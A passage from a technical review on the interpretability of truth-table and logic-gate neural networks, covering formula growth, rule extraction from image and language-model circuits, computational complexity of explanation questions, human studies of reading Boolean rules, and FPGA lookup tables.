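- **Depth.** When units feed other units, the combined formula can become enormous.
- **Breadth.** When many rules vote on one answer, a reader has to weigh them all together.
- **Meaning.** Beyond the first layer, and often in it, the variables stand for things that have no names.

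A network can have one of these problems without the others. TT-rules models have a single layer of blocks and mostly sensible column names, so their main problem is breadth. An image classifier usually has all three.

### Depth

In three layers of units that each read six binary inputs, a first-layer unit depends on 6 inputs, a second-layer unit on up to 36, and a third-layer unit on up to 216. One third-layer unit and everything below it make 43 units (1 + 6 + 36). Each has a table of 64 rows, so 2,752 rows describe this part of the network completely. Each unit's table can be listed in full, but a single table for their combined function would have 2^216 rows, or about 10^65, which is too many to list.

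We can combine formulas without enumeration by replacing each variable in the upper formula with the formula of the unit it stands for. Suppose a unit computes A AND B AND C AND D, and each letter stands for a lower unit whose DNF has five terms of three literals. (TT-SPARSE's six-input nodes average slightly more than this.) To write the result as one DNF, we pick one term from each of the four lower formulas in every possible way, which gives up to 5^4 = 625 terms of 12 literals each. The five separate formulas have 64 literals in total, and the combined one has up to 7,500.

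A NOT makes this worse, because an input makes A false only if it contradicts all five of A's terms. It can contradict each term by failing any one of three literals, so there are 3^5 = 243 ways to make A false. Changing A to NOT A in the upper formula therefore raises the total from 625 terms to 243 × 125 = 30,375. If no variable occurs twice, minimisation can't remove any of these terms. Units in real networks often share inputs, so some terms contradict themselves or make others redundant, and the true number is usually lower.

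*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) says that earlier methods have mostly stayed with small networks partly because layer-by-layer extraction and substitution takes a lot of computation. The method it describes, NEUROLOGIC, works from patterns of neural activity instead.

Leaving the layers separate also avoids the growth. Anyone can read 64 literals in a minute or two. But the upper formula is then about A, B, C and D, and the reader learns nothing from it until those letters mean something.

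Depth may not prevent inspection if the units' rules combine into a simple rule. Suppose each of the 43 units outputs 1 when an odd number of its six inputs are 1. The whole circuit then outputs 1 when an odd number of all 216 inputs are 1. Someone who recognises what the units do can work this out immediately, although the DNF would need 2^215 terms. But there is no reason to expect the rules of most trained units to combine this simply.

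### Breadth

A weighted vote is easy to state, but it is hard to say which combinations of rules produce a yes. The small TT-rules model of the Adult data has 130 rules. If they all had equal weights and the model output yes whenever more than half of them held, writing the vote as a DNF over the rules would take about 9 × 10^37 terms.

Nobody would write out that DNF, since "more than half of these rules hold" is much shorter. But a reader can't tell from the short version what kind of person gets a yes. Even to be certain of the answer for one person, the reader has to find 66 rules that hold or 65 that don't.

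A rule's importance also depends on the other rules. A rule with a weight of 1 changes the answer only if the rest of the vote is nearly tied, so a reader can understand the rule and still not know whether it matters for a given person. Very unequal weights would help, because a few heavy rules could then settle most cases. Without such weights, a vote over hundreds of short rules can't be summarized in much less space than the full list takes.

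### Literals without names

In a footnote to the 2023 version of their TTnet preprint, Benamira and colleagues qualify their claim of interpretability, writing that linear models, shallow decision trees and TTnet are interpretable "only if the features they are trained on are interpretable". Most census columns meet this condition. But knowing that the pixel in row 14, column 9 is bright tells a reader almost nothing about whether a picture shows a 3.

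Second-layer literals are harder to interpret, since each stands for the output of another formula. In some models, even the first layer of truth tables has this problem. The TTnet versions that do best on photographs begin with an ordinary convolutional layer with real-valued weights, so the variables in their first truth tables are that layer's outputs rather than pixels.

Small tables don't solve this. In the 2024 paper, Benamira and colleagues varied the number of inputs per table on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 77.5% with 4 inputs, 84.3% with 12 and 89.1% with 24. Each table in the 4-input model has sixteen rows, so anyone could read one. But all of these models start with the ordinary layer, so the reader wouldn't know what the rows referred to.

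#### Drawing the formulas

Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, tried to make image rules readable by turning them into pictures. Their method, the Deep Convolutional DNF Learner, starts with a trained network that passes only binary signals between its layers. For each filter, it collects patches of the training images and the filter's outputs for them, then searches for a DNF that reproduces those outputs with few errors. In the main experiments, each DNF had 40 terms. The outputs of these formulas become the inputs for the next layer's formulas, and so on up to the final answer, such as whether the picture shows a 3.

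On handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, rules extracted layer by layer and chained together agreed with the network more often than rules learned only from the pictures and the network's final answers. The chained rules are still approximations, and the network was more accurate on all three data sets. Merging the chain into one formula could make it too large to be useful. If a second-layer DNF had 40 terms with three literals each, and every literal stood for a 40-term formula, substitution could produce 40 × 40^3 = 2.56 million terms.

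Each term becomes a picture in which white pixels must be on, black pixels must be off and grey pixels don't matter. When few terms were allowed, a picture often highlighted a single pixel. When many were allowed, there were too many pictures to look at, so Burkhardt and colleagues added them all up, and the sum looks rather like a typical digit or shirt.

Unfortunately, adding the pictures removes the logic. The formulas

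- (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4)
- (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x4)

give exactly the same picture, because each contains the same four plain literals once. The masking rule from the encryption chip does even worse. In (x1 AND x5) OR (NOT x1 AND NOT x5), each variable is white in one term and black in the other, so the two cancel out. The most convincing rule that anyone has extracted from a truth-table network would appear as a plain grey image.

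The published pictures also come from a simpler network than the one used in the accuracy tests. It has one convolutional layer, and its filter is as large as the image. On handwritten digits, smaller filters didn't give interpretable pictures. In their 2020 preprint, Burkhardt and colleagues said that people could identify the rule pictures by eye more easily than pictures of the network's own filters. In the published version, they dropped this claim, called the two comparable, and concluded that formulas for real-world data are too large for people to inspect.

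#### Gate counts for images

The number of gates in TTnet's image models shows how much there would be to read. Handwritten digits (MNIST) need far fewer than photographs.

| TTnet version | MNIST accuracy | MNIST gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, small | 97.2% | 46,000 | 51.8% | 12 million |
| 2023, big | 98.0% | 360,000 | 70.2% | 6.0 billion |
| 2024, small | 97.4% | 34,000 | 50.1% | 565,000 |
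| 2024, big | 98.3% | 188,000 | 70.8% | 189 million |

The CIFAR-10 counts fell by a factor of 20 to 30 between the two versions, with little change in accuracy. Another model in the 2024 paper, with the ordinary first layer, reaches 84.6% accuracy with 1.2 billion gates.

The MNIST gate counts leave out the final layer, which combines the rules' outputs by vote. According to a note in the 2024 paper, that layer needs 360,000 gates in the small model and 2.9 million in the big one, more than ten times as many as all the truth tables that feed it.

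More recent circuits are much smaller. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports 97.96% on MNIST with 4,000 gates. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 circuit that reaches 85% on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 29 million gates, about a fortieth of what TTnet used for similar accuracy. But these circuits are still much larger than the learned Game of Life circuit, which was too large to read at 336 gates.

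### Simplifying whole circuits

Minimising each table separately may miss savings across the network, so several recent papers simplify the whole circuit. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) works backwards from the outputs. It leaves out every gate that no output depends on, replaces gates that have a constant output with that constant, and bypasses gates that only copy or negate a signal. Full logic synthesis can do more, but the resulting gate counts are similar to those in earlier papers.

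*Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025) uses a logic solver to find and merge logically equivalent gates. When a network had learned only its first set of connections, the solver removed almost nothing. When it had also learned deeper connections, the solver found duplicates, but removing them only brought the network down to about the same size as before. Trained circuits therefore seem to contain few exact copies to remove.

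Learned circuits can still be far larger than necessary, as the Game of Life circuit was. A program that looks for equivalent gates probably wouldn't find the 26-gate design inside the learned circuit, because the two may share very few intermediate signals. To find it, the program would need a way to represent counting.

Allowing some errors makes more reduction possible. The same paper reports a method, based on how similarly gates behave on data, that cut a network from 9,000 gates to about 4,500. The result was as accurate as a network trained at the smaller size. This reduction is useful for hardware, but 4,500 gates are hardly easier to read than 9,000.

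In another group of networks, both the gates and their connections are learned during training. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) extracts the learned rules and shortens them with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. That can help with long rules, but the network still classifies by a vote that adds up the rules for each class.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, train differentiable logic networks to imitate an ordinary neural network, which improves accuracy by up to 15% on some of their 20 tabular data sets. Their design feeds the original inputs into every intermediate layer as well as the first. A gate deep in the network can therefore combine a named column with an unnamed signal, which should make at least half of its formula understandable. They call these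 networks interpretable by construction, but they measure only accuracy, the number of gate operations and model size.

#### Explaining one decision

A reader who can't understand a whole circuit may still want to know why it gave a particular answer. *eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) traces answers backwards through networks of two-input gates. It uses a small network, with two layers of 2,500 gates each, that classifies black-and-white MNIST digits with 91.2% accuracy. Each digit's score is the number of 1s among its 250 gates in the last layer. Each of those gates depends on at most four pixels, so up to 1,000 paths lead from pixels to one digit's score.

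The tracing program follows the active paths back to the pixels and tracks every NOT on the way. A pixel gets a plus on a path if its presence supports the answer and a minus if its absence does. The program then adds the signs for each pixel and draws the totals as a map. In the tests, changing the picture in the direction of this map generally changed the network's answer faster than following two standard gradient-based maps.

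The map shows which pixels matter, but not how they combine. If a pixel gets a plus on one path and a minus on another, the two signs cancel, as they do in the summed pictures of Burkhardt and colleagues. So a network made entirely of explicit logic gates gets the same kind of explanation that people already use for ordinary networks.

Wormald and colleagues also used the maps to extract smaller networks that recognise a single digit. These were 87% smaller and lost 3.8% in accuracy for that digit. Most of the reduction seems to follow from the wiring. A digit's 250 last-layer gates take input from at most 500 first-layer gates, so at least 85% of the network plays no part in recognising that digit.

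### Questions that are hard even for computers

Instead of reading the formulas, a reader could try to answer specific questions about the circuit, such as which inputs would have to change to get a different output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. The decision diagrams it covers include ROBDDs. Answering a question is "fast" if the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

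| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | One weighted sum | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

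Nobody knows a fast method for the questions not marked "fast". Theorists believe the last two questions about multilayer networks are harder than NP-complete ones. The third question involves one search inside another. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes it as guessing a set of inputs and then checking that no setting of the remaining inputs changes the answer.

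Small truth tables don't make these questions easier once they are combined. Tables with two inputs each are enough to build any CNF formula. If the resulting circuit outputs 0 for some input, asking whether any change to that input would make it output 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The connection extends to ordinary neural networks because a program can convert any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time, a fact that *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses.

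Even a single layer can make the questions hard if it ends in a vote. We can turn a CNF formula with three literals in each group into such a model by making each group a rule with a weight of 1. If the formula has 100 groups and the cut-off is 99.5, the model outputs yes only when all 100 rules hold. Finding out whether it ever does so again means solving a satisfiability problem, even though each rule has only three literals and every variable may have a clear name. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves a related result for tree ensembles, in which many decision trees vote. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a minimal set of inputs that, when changed, would change the ensemble's answer with a given probability.

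This explains why drawing each TT-rules rule as a decision diagram helps less than we might expect. Three of the four questions are easy to answer for a single diagram, but the methods that make them easy don't apply to a sum of diagrams, because the sum is not itself a decision diagram.

These results are about worst cases, and real networks may be easier. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated whole logic-gate networks into input for a logic solver and checked them for robustness and fairness on five data sets. A solver can therefore answer some questions that no reader could, provided someone knows which questions to ask. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A computer can answer a question easily even if the answer means nothing to a person.

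### Two language models as truth tables

The circuits that Li and colleagues made from DistilGPT2 and BERT are the most ambitious test of whether people can read combined truth tables. They are deep, use a large vote, and have almost no named signals above the level of words.

A result in the paper's appendix shows how little exact tables can help on their own. Li and colleagues stored the networks' numbers in an eight-bit format, which makes multiplying two of them a Boolean function, and minimised its tables exactly. The resulting circuit has 240 AND terms and 1,222 literals, and is correct for all 64,516 pairs of numbers. When they used it for every multiplication in BERT's attention, the part of the network that compares words with one another, the predictions stayed the same on every validation and test tweet. The tables are exact and minimised, and we know they represent multiplication,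 but they don't make BERT easier to understand.

#### How the circuit works

The main conversion therefore replaces the numbers with a much smaller set of discrete states. The task is to sort tweets into four emotions. The network splits a tweet into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of blocks, 6 in DistilGPT2 and 12 in BERT. The converted circuit works like this:

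1. A large table gives each token a starting state, depending on the token and its position in the tweet.
2. In each block, twelve attention heads select tokens that are relevant to the current one. The original network does this by multiplying lists of numbers. The circuit gives the tokens short codes and looks up a score for each pair in a small table.
3. The circuit records facts about the selection, such as "head 8 selects a token in state *a*". Li and colleagues call these facts predicates.
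4. Rules about the predicates move each token to a new state for the next block.
5. After the last block, every predicate that holds for the final token adds a whole number of votes for or against each emotion.

Step 2 has two versions. One compares the integer scores and keeps the tokens whose scores are close to the highest. The other replaces the comparison with a learned Boolean rule, so every step before the final vote is a rule.

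Li and colleagues compare both with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word piece a weight for each emotion and ignores word order. "Agreement" is the share of test tweets on which a model gives the same answer as the original network.

| Model | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
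| Circuit that compares scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit with rules only | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The version most like a set of rules is less accurate than the bag of words, clearly for DistilGPT2 and slightly for BERT. The version that compares scores is more accurate than the bag of words, by 2.5 and 6 percentage points. But it disagrees with the original network on about three in ten tweets, so it explains that network poorly, even if it might work well as a replacement.

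The circuits did better relative to the bag of words on tweets from other tasks, where the score-comparing circuit agreed with DistilGPT2 62.1% of the time and the bag of words 42.8%. This suggests that the circuit has captured something about how the network works, not only which words go with which emotion.

Li and colleagues retrained the remaining blocks after converting each one, so we can see how each conversion affected accuracy. In the run they plot, converting up to three blocks did no harm, and accuracy rose slightly. Each further conversion lowered both accuracy and agreement. They prove that the error of the complete circuit is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. This is better than if the errors multiplied, but the sum over 6 or 12 blocks can still be large.

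#### How much there is to read

The score-comparing circuit for DistilGPT2 has 240,439 literals, and the one for BERT has 476,916. Reading the smaller circuit at one literal per second would take almost three days. Only 12,006 of its literals belong to the rules that move tokens between states. Nearly all the others are in the tables that assign codes and scores.

The rules-only circuit is shorter, with 124,172 literals for DistilGPT2. The rules for selecting and moving tokens use 6,920 of these, about as many as a mid-sized TT-rules model has. The other 117,252 assign codes to states, and a reader needs them to know what the rules refer to.

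These figures exclude the table of starting states, which takes up 99% of the storage in the score-comparing circuit for DistilGPT2. The table is a lookup list with no formula to read.

#### One tweet

Li and colleagues work through an example, "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying-face emoji. The score-comparing circuit for DistilGPT2 correctly answers sadness, with 1,909 more votes than for joy. Of the 2,475 predicates that can vote, 73 hold for this tweet. These are the three strongest:

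| Predicate | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state *a* | +127 | −57 | 184 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state *b* | +94 | −53 | 147 |
| Head 8 selects a token in state *a* | +82 | −58 | 140 |

The token in state *a* is part of the emoji, so two of the three predicates indicate that the circuit has detected the crying face, which is a sensible reason to answer sadness. But together the three account for only 471 votes, about a quarter of the lead. Without them, sadness would still be 1,438 votes ahead of joy. The rest of the lead comes from 70 weaker predicates and a fixed starting score, which the explanation doesn't cover. To check the total, a reader would also have to confirm that the other 2,402 predicates don't hold.

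One block further down, the five-condition rule that put the emoji in state *a* applies because two heads select "cry", another selects the emoji itself, two select "exhausted", and a fifth condition rules out a state whose meaning Li and colleagues don't give. The circuit therefore treats the emoji as sad partly because of the words before it, a relation that a bag of words can't represent.

The example stops there, with four blocks still to go. This tweet has about eight tokens, and each has only one state at a time, so a complete trace would have to explain roughly 40 changes of state below the last block. For each change, the reader may have to check what twelve heads selected, which in this version means comparing scores. The trace would be much longer if the reader couldn't reuse earlier results. If every rule had five conditions and each condition led to another rule, it would pass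 through 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 conditions.

In any circuit, a person can trace one decision by visiting each gate at most once, however deep the circuit is. The numbers become enormous only when someone wants one formula that covers every possible input. A patient analyst could trace the decision on a short tweet in a day or so and would then know exactly why the circuit gave that answer, but would know much less about its answer to the next tweet.

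#### Rules or weights?

Li and colleagues argue that reading hundreds of tables is still much better than reading weights. DistilGPT2 has 81.9 million parameters with no individual meaning, whereas a predicate is true or false for each token. An analyst can therefore list the tokens for which it is true and the rules that use it. For any one tweet, most predicates don't hold and add no votes. The rules can also express combinations such as "this word and not that one", which the bag of words can't.

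The comparison with weights is convincing. We could not have learned that the emoji's state depends on "cry" and "exhausted" by reading 81.9 million numbers. But the names in the explanation come from looking at which tokens share a state, and we can do something similar with ordinary networks by listing the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. The truth tables give the exact steps between states, but not what the states mean.

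The bag of words is also a harder comparison for the tables than the weights are. For the same tweet, it would list the tweet's words with a number for each. It would miss the way "cry" affects the emoji, but every item on the list would already have a name.

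## Can people use Boolean rules of this size?

Estimates such as one second per literal or one day per tweet assume a patient reader who never makes a mistake. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested real people, but on much smaller rules than most truth-table networks produce.

### Learning a category from its table

In 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how hard it is to learn categories based on three yes-or-no features. Three features allow eight objects, and each category contained four of them. These categories fall into six types if we ignore which feature plays which part and which of its values counts as yes. Type I was the easiest to learn, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

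Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, noticed that this order matches the length of each type's shortest formula, and tested the idea on 215 people and 41 types of category with three or four features. The objects were pictures of amoebas that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants saw every possible amoeba on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of a species, and then classified the amoebas one at a time. The screen was a truth table of 8 or 16 rows in pictures, so this is a fairly direct test of how well people can take in a small table.

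People made more mistakes when the shortest formula was longer, and did better when the members of the species were the smaller of the two groups. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in performance, and the fit was worse with four features than with three. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it extends beyond Boolean categories.

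Feldman used rough methods such as factoring to look for the shortest formulas, but missed shorter ones for types III and IV. The letters a, b and c stand for the features.

| Type | The category | Feldman's length | Correct length | Literals in the shortest DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are the same | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| III | (NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
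| IV | at most one feature is on | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| V | a is off and b and c are not both on, or all three are on | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| VI | an even number of features are on | 10 | 10 | 12 |

With the correct lengths, types II and III tie, although people find type II easier. Types III, IV and V now have three different lengths, although people find them about equally hard. The easiest type still has the shortest formula and the hardest type the longest, but formula length no longer matches difficulty exactly, and that match was what prompted the study. One possible reason for the mismatch is that counting literals ignores how many different features a person has to watch, which is only two for type II but all three for type III.

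Type VI, parity, was the hardest for people even though "an even number" describes it completely. Type IV, "at most one", was no easier than types III and V. People may not think of counting when the features are a dark nucleus and a large one. If so, they probably wouldn't notice a counting rule in a unit whose inputs are age, marital status and education either, and a program that prints "at least two of these" would help.

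### Working out a rule's answer

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested how well people could use formulas, which Feldman's participants never saw. They put 60 questions to each of 25 people at MIT about simple software agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Each question showed a situation and a rule, and participants had to work out whether the agent would act. One rule had an agent merge left if there was no vehicle to its left and one in front, or no vehicle to its left and one to its right. The researchers designed some agents to behave badly so that common sense wouldn't give away the answer.

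Participants were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. The rules came in eight logical forms, all written as indented lists in English. Booth and colleagues had expected DNF to be the easiest, but neither DNF nor CNF had a significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence. People took longer on larger formulas and were less confident, but they were not significantly less accurate.

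Participants also took longer with rules in the form of a decision diagram. This is weak evidence against the diagrams in TT-rules, because participants read the decisions as nested sentences instead of seeing a drawing.

Participants had more trouble with negation. When asked which connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 named "none of". Minimisation algorithms treat x and NOT x as equally long, and their output often contains many NOTs. The shortest rule in the TT-rules paper, x3 AND NOT x0 AND NOT x1 AND NOT x2, means "x3 and none of the others".

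In pilot studies, Booth and colleagues had to drop two further forms because participants were unwilling to work through such long formulas. One of these forms lists every combination of inputs that makes the rule true, which is the same as listing the table rows that end in 1, before any minimisation. So minimisation seems to matter to readers.

Yet people may find tables easy enough to use when they are presented as tables. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared three ways of presenting a model that evaluates credit applications. Judged on accuracy, speed and confidence, their 51 non-expert participants did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the decision for each. Two other studies, both with experts, favoured decision trees, and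 Booth and colleagues point out that the three studies also measured interpretability differently. It is therefore unclear which format is best, and turning a small table into a formula may not always help the reader.

### What slows readers down

The most detailed evidence comes from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They wrote sets of rules about the foods aliens like or the medicines they need, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule was "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". Participants had to choose a suitable meal or medicine, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

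Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing to get a set of three practice questions right in two attempts. Some of them were probably clicking through for the payment. Still, the results come from people who could already handle small logical rules.

The table shows how each change affected the time that people took to answer correctly.

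| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. (Lage and colleagues write that the number of rules and items mattered significantly only for recipes, but their printed p-values are much smaller for medicines, so they may have swapped the two.) None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether a change would alter the answer than when they only had to work out the answer. Auditors often need to ask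 the harder kind of question, such as whether a model would treat someone differently if they were of another race.

A "new concept" was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once. Giving it a name and a separate definition made people slower than repeating the whole combination, which surprised the researchers. Logic synthesis relies on shared intermediate results, so it can make a circuit smaller but slower to read. The slowdown may have come from the names, which participants had never seen before. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. A name like "husband" might therefore help readers of a census model, but one like "signal n47" probably wouldn't.

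*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the longer account of the same experiments, also describes pilot studies in which ANDs and ORs did not differ significantly in their effect. This fits the finding that DNF and CNF are about equally easy to use.

#### A limit of 50?

Soegeng and colleagues cite this research for their claim that people can't understand rule sets with a complexity above 50, but neither account of the experiments contains such a limit. The number may come from the largest rule set, which had ten rules with five items in each conclusion. But participants could use that set, and their accuracy did not fall significantly as rules got longer or more numerous. Soegeng and colleagues also cite the research as evidence that mental effort grows non-linearly with complexity, but Lage and colleagues fitted only straight lines to the response times.

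People may well give up on rules above some number of literals, perhaps around 50, but nobody in these experiments read enough rules to find that number. We therefore shouldn't conclude that the eight TT-SPARSE models below 50 literals are readable or that the other twenty are not.

### Reading circuits

Engineers who reverse-engineer computer chips do something close to reading a logic-gate network. They recover a chip's netlist, a diagram of its gates and connections, and try to work out what the chip does. They may be looking for stolen designs or malicious changes. A netlist can have thousands or millions of gates.

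Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) observe in *I see an IC* that single gates are easy to understand but that combining several "quickly becomes a major challenge". They recorded the eye movements and spoken thoughts of 41 people who worked on circuits with three switches and two outputs. Participants had to find switch positions that would light the bulbs without setting off a danger sign. Three switches have only eight settings, and participants could try again after a wrong answer, so they could succeed without understanding the circuit. The experiment mainly tested eye tracking as a research method, and it showed that the method can identify which gate a person is looking at.

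The circuits came from a program described in *REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2023). The team designed it because experts are hard to recruit. One earlier study had trained students for 14 weeks and ended up with nine participants. Fourteen professionals confirmed that the program's puzzles resemble parts of their work. Becker and colleagues then tested 109 novices and 61 people with some experience. People with faster mental processing tended to do better. Experience made little difference on the simpler circuits, and on the harder ones it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

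Professionals can't rely on reading gates one at a time, so they use software to find standard modules in the netlist and to group single wires into numbers, and then reason about those larger parts. Becker and colleagues describe a case study by Klix and colleagues in which fairly small circuits still needed manual inspection and correction.

This strategy works because a human designer built the chip from familiar parts. No one builds a trained network that way, so an engineer who looked for an adder in the learned Game of Life circuit might not find one, even after a long search.

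Security researchers also try to exploit the difficulty of reading circuits. Becker and colleagues discuss "cognitive obfuscation", or designing a circuit to overload the mental abilities of anyone analysing it. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists measuring the human factor as an open challenge, including the basic question of which parts of a netlist count as simple. Nobody yet has a tested formula for predicting whether a person can understand a given circuit.

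### How far the results reach

These are the largest sizes in the experiments, next to some truth-table models.

| What people read | Size |
|---|---|
| Categories of amoebas (Feldman) | 4 features, 16 objects |
| Rules about aliens (Lage and colleagues) | 10 rules |
| Circuits (Walendy and colleagues) | 3 inputs, 2 outputs |
| **What truth-table networks produce** | |
| One six-input TT-SPARSE node, on average | 64 rows, 19 literals |
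| Small TT-rules model of the Adult data | 130 rules, 673 conditions |
| Big TT-rules model of the Adult data | 288 rules, 22,896 conditions |

A single minimised table is close in size to the rules tested in experiments. Most people who can follow simple logic could probably work out its output correctly in a minute or so if the inputs have names. A few hundred rules are far more than the experiments tested, so the results support only rough guesses about whether people could use that many.

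One such guess uses the averages of Booth and colleagues. The rules in the small Adult model have about five conditions each, so they may be about as hard as the driving rules. At 32.5 seconds per rule, checking all 130 against one person's data would take about 70 minutes. With an error rate of 7.4%, the reader would get about ten rules wrong, which could change the final answer if the vote was close. Readers would get faster with practice, but they would probably also make more mistakes as they got bored.

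The four diagrams that TT-rules learned for its best-known example are much easier to work through. At the same rates, a reader would need a little over two minutes for all four, and about one reader in four would get at least one diagram wrong.

Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because adding up votes is harder than applying one rule. With the alien rules, participants could look for the lines that mentioned the facts they had and skip the rest, which a weighted vote doesn't allow. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes an experiment that counted the mental operations a person needs to predict a model's output, such as arithmetic for a regression and Boolean tests for a tree. People found models harder to interpret as the number of operations grew, and a TT-rules model requires both arithmetic and Boolean tests.

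These experiments test whether people can work out an answer or learn a category, but not whether they can say what a learned rule is for. Lage and colleagues deliberately used aliens to remove the background knowledge that would help with this. An economist reading the Adult rules would have that knowledge, and might use it to spot a mistake in the model or might be tempted to see a sensible reason for a meaningless rule.

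### Who has read the rules?

There seems to be no published user study of a truth-table or logic-gate network. Benamira and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with their own analysis of the Adult model. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) treats networks of two-input gates as interpretable because a program can extract logic rules from them. According to *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022), Brudermueller and colleagues argue that small networks of AND and NOT gates are interpretable enough to help with decisions about patients.

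In this field, then, the claim that rules are readable rests on researchers' inspection of their own models. They know the data, choose which example to print, and want the method to work. If anyone can read these rules, they should be able to, but even they can make mistakes, as the published description of the Adult rules shows.

A proper test wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could give one group the rules and another group the accuracy score and a list of the most important columns, then ask both to predict the model's answers and find an error planted in the model. An online experiment like that of Lage and colleagues, which paid participants $3 each, would be enough for a start. It would also show whether readers do better with the minimised formula, the decision diagram or the original table.

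### Specialists, software and language models

Ordinary readers may be the wrong people to test, because a specialist can search the rules with software and a language model can process 673 conditions.

Specialists have some success. The encryption researchers recognised the masking rule, but they had to cut the network down first. Expertise also helps most when the expert already has a good idea of what to look for.

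Researchers could try using a language model to write the missing description. Given a unit's table and input names, the model might produce "at least five of these nine risk factors". Truth tables make these descriptions unusually easy to check. If the model also writes the description as a short program, a computer can run it on all 512 rows of a nine-input table and list every disagreement. For an ordinary unit with hundreds of real-valued inputs, researchers can check a description only on a sample.

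The check can confirm that a description matches the table, but not that "risk factors" is a good name for the nine inputs. A description of a whole network is also harder to check, because the network's full table is too large to list. If a table has no short exact description, a language model would have to give a long one or leave something out.

If people read only the language model's summary, the summary's length and clarity matter more to them than the length of the formulas. The formulas would still be useful for checking the summary, but a program can check it against a formula of any length, or against the truth table itself.

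## Does the table constraint deliver interpretability or efficient inference?

Speed and verification, the original aims of truth-table networks, don't require a formula that means anything to a person.

### How a truth table fits on a chip

FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that run networks like LogicNets, contain thousands of small memories called lookup tables, or LUTs. A typical LUT has six inputs and stores 64 bits, one for each combination of input values. The input values form an address, and the LUT outputs the bit stored there.

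A LUT is therefore a truth table in hardware. To put a unit with six binary inputs on the chip, a program computes the unit's output for each of the 64 possible input combinations and copies the results into one LUT. The chip then does no multiplication and fetches no weights for that unit.

Larger truth tables need several LUTs. Andronic, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *ConvLUT*, use a formula from *LogicNets* for the number. For n binary inputs and one output, it is

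(2^(n−4) − (−1)^n) / 3

This gives 1 LUT for 6 inputs, 11 for 9, 85 for 12 and 1,365 for 16. Synthesis software can use fewer if the table has a suitable structure.

The number of LUTs is a poor measure of readability. A six-input AND has 6 literals and the shortest DNF for six-input parity has 192, but each function fits in one LUT. Nine-input parity, whose shortest DNF has 256 terms, fits in two LUTs, one that computes the parity of six inputs and one that combines the result with the remaining three.

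### Putting more into each table

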